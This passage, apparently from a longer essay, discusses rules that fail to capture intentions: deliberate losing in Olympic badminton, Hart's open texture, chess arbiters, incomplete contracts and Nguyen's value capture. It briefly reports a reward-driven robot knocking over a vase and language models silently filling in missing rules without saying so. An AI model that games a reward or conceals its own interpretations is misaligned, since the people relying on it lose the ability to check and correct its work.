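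The three theories don't split clearly for or against the disqualifications. A formalist can support them, because the clause about best efforts was a written rule, but still has to interpret that clause. The customs of sport can be cited for either side. Spectators were furious, but basketball teams rest their best players in a final group game, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Olympics* points out. South Korea's coach said the Chinese had started the deliberate losing.

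Interpretivists have the clearest explanation of what went wrong. A badminton match is supposed to show who plays better, and it can't do that when both sides try to lose. It is harder to say who was to blame. The Independent reports that the federation had introduced the group stage for these Olympics, and some players blamed the new format. In a straight knockout, a pair has no reason to lose on purpose, because losing eliminates it.

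### What a program for "best efforts" would need

Suppose the federation had used software to enforce the clause by flagging any game whose longest rally was under five shots. The software might flag a very strong pair for beating a weak one quickly, and pairs that wanted to lose would soon learn to exchange ten gentle shots before missing.

Comparing players with their own past performance would work better. If a pair normally serves into the net once in 50 serves, the chance that it does so at least five times in ten by accident is less than one in a million. The comparison would catch clumsy attempts to lose, but it would probably miss a pair that aimed a few smashes slightly wide, because its results would look like an ordinary bad day.

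The clause is hard to apply because it compares what the players did with what they could have done. An exhausted pair and an unwilling pair can produce identical recordings, as the two robots in the cellar did. Yu gave another explanation, that the Chinese pair was saving energy for the knockout rounds. Software could rule on that only if it had information about the players' reasons and the federation had decided whether saving energy is allowed.

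The organisers could instead remove the temptation, for example by drawing the quarter-finals by lot after all the group matches. But a pair that had already qualified would still gain nothing by winning, so it might not try its hardest.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the term "open texture" for the uncertainty about how general rules apply to borderline cases. In his example, a rule against vehicles in a park clearly excludes cars, but its wording doesn't settle whether it excludes a toy car. Hart argued that more careful drafting can't remove all of this uncertainty, because rule makers can't foresee every case and haven't yet decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. This complicates the idea that a specification error is a gap between the rules and what their makers intended. When Mack blocked the catcher, baseball's rule makers may not have had any intention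 about such a play.

FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, states in the preface to its laws that they cannot cover every situation, and that arbiters should then reason from similar cases that the laws do cover. It also warns that too detailed a rule might prevent an arbiter from finding a fair solution. GDL descriptions of chess leave all of this out, which does no harm in a match between two programs because problems such as broken clocks and ringing telephones don't arise.

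Contracts have the same kind of gaps. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares contracts with the reward functions people write for machines. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but the buyer presumably doesn't mean to pay for rotten ones. Some gaps exist because nobody thought of a case, and others because covering the case would cost too much or because no court could verify what happened, as with a promise to use "best efforts". Sometimes the parties leave a gap deliberately and expect a judge with better information to fill it later.

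Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate the difference between people and machines with a worker who is paid for each box carried across a room. A vase appears in the way, which the contract doesn't mention. The worker walks around it, knowing that a court or an employer would treat breaking it as a violation, or that breaking it would bring guilt. A robot rewarded for each box knocks the vase over. A penalty for broken vases would fix this case, but it could be the wrong rule if the boxes held equipment that injured patients urgently needed.

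The researchers conclude that a robot, like the worker, would have to consult outside norms. They think writing all those norms into the robot is as impossible as writing a complete contract. Their conclusion is a conjecture, which they propose as a research programme without a working system.

A program can at least leave room for outside judgement:

```
if referee_finds_lack_of_effort(match, pair):
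    disqualify(pair)
```

A computer can run the second line, but the first needs a person's decision, so the written specification is no longer complete. The London referee's black card shows how unstable the missing part can be. A language model could make the decision instead, since such models have already filled in the missing rules of farmers without indicating that they had done so. Its output would have to include how it interpreted the clause.

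### When the score replaces the goal

In all these cases, the written rule fails to match an intention that stays the same. People can also change to fit the rule. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes people whose values are rich, subtle or still forming. An institution or a device gives them a simpler version of those values, usually a number, and that version comes to dominate their decisions. In one of Nguyen's examples, two people on holiday in Europe refuse to go to the opera because it wouldn't add enough steps to their Fitbits.

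People can use a simple measure without value capture as long as they keep checking it against what they wanted. Someone who wants to feel healthier can aim for a daily number of steps, ask after a few months whether it is helping, and drop the target if it isn't. Nguyen also describes a less visible form of value capture, in which academics still say they care about truth but judge every article by its citations, so asking them about their goals would not reveal the change.

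Nguyen's main evidence comes from a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before a magazine began to rank the schools, applicants had to think about what kind of lawyer they wanted to be. Afterwards, most applicants in the online discussions they studied seemed to want only the highest-ranked school they could get into. Employers care about the rankings too, and Nguyen accepts that some applicants were making a sensible career choice and that many schools were responding to incentives without any change in their values. Online posts can't fully show whether an applicant's values had changed or the applicant was just responding to incentives.

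In *The Score*, which Penguin published in January 2026, Nguyen examines why scores can give great pleasure in games but do harm elsewhere. Part of the reason is that players can choose a game and stop when they like, whereas students can't easily opt out of grades. In Audible's *Once you know “The Score,” you’ll see it everywhere*, Nguyen says the worry is that people stop designing their own scoring systems and let large institutions do it for them. *Whose Game Are You Playing?* (2026), a November episode of Freakonomics Radio, applies the argument to grades, likes and step counts.

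Value capture would also weaken the basic check on a specification, which is to compare what happened with what somebody wanted. In the earlier example, a student who set out to do well in school but now cares only about grades will find nothing wrong with a program that counts grades. The program matches what the student wants only because the student has given up the rest of the original goal.

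Sometimes it is better not to reward the part of a job that is easy to measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite economists who argue for paying teachers a fixed salary instead of tying pay to test scores, because teachers might otherwise neglect skills such as creative problem-solving. A fixed salary removes a strong incentive to raise scores, and someone still has to visit the classroom to see how the teaching is going.
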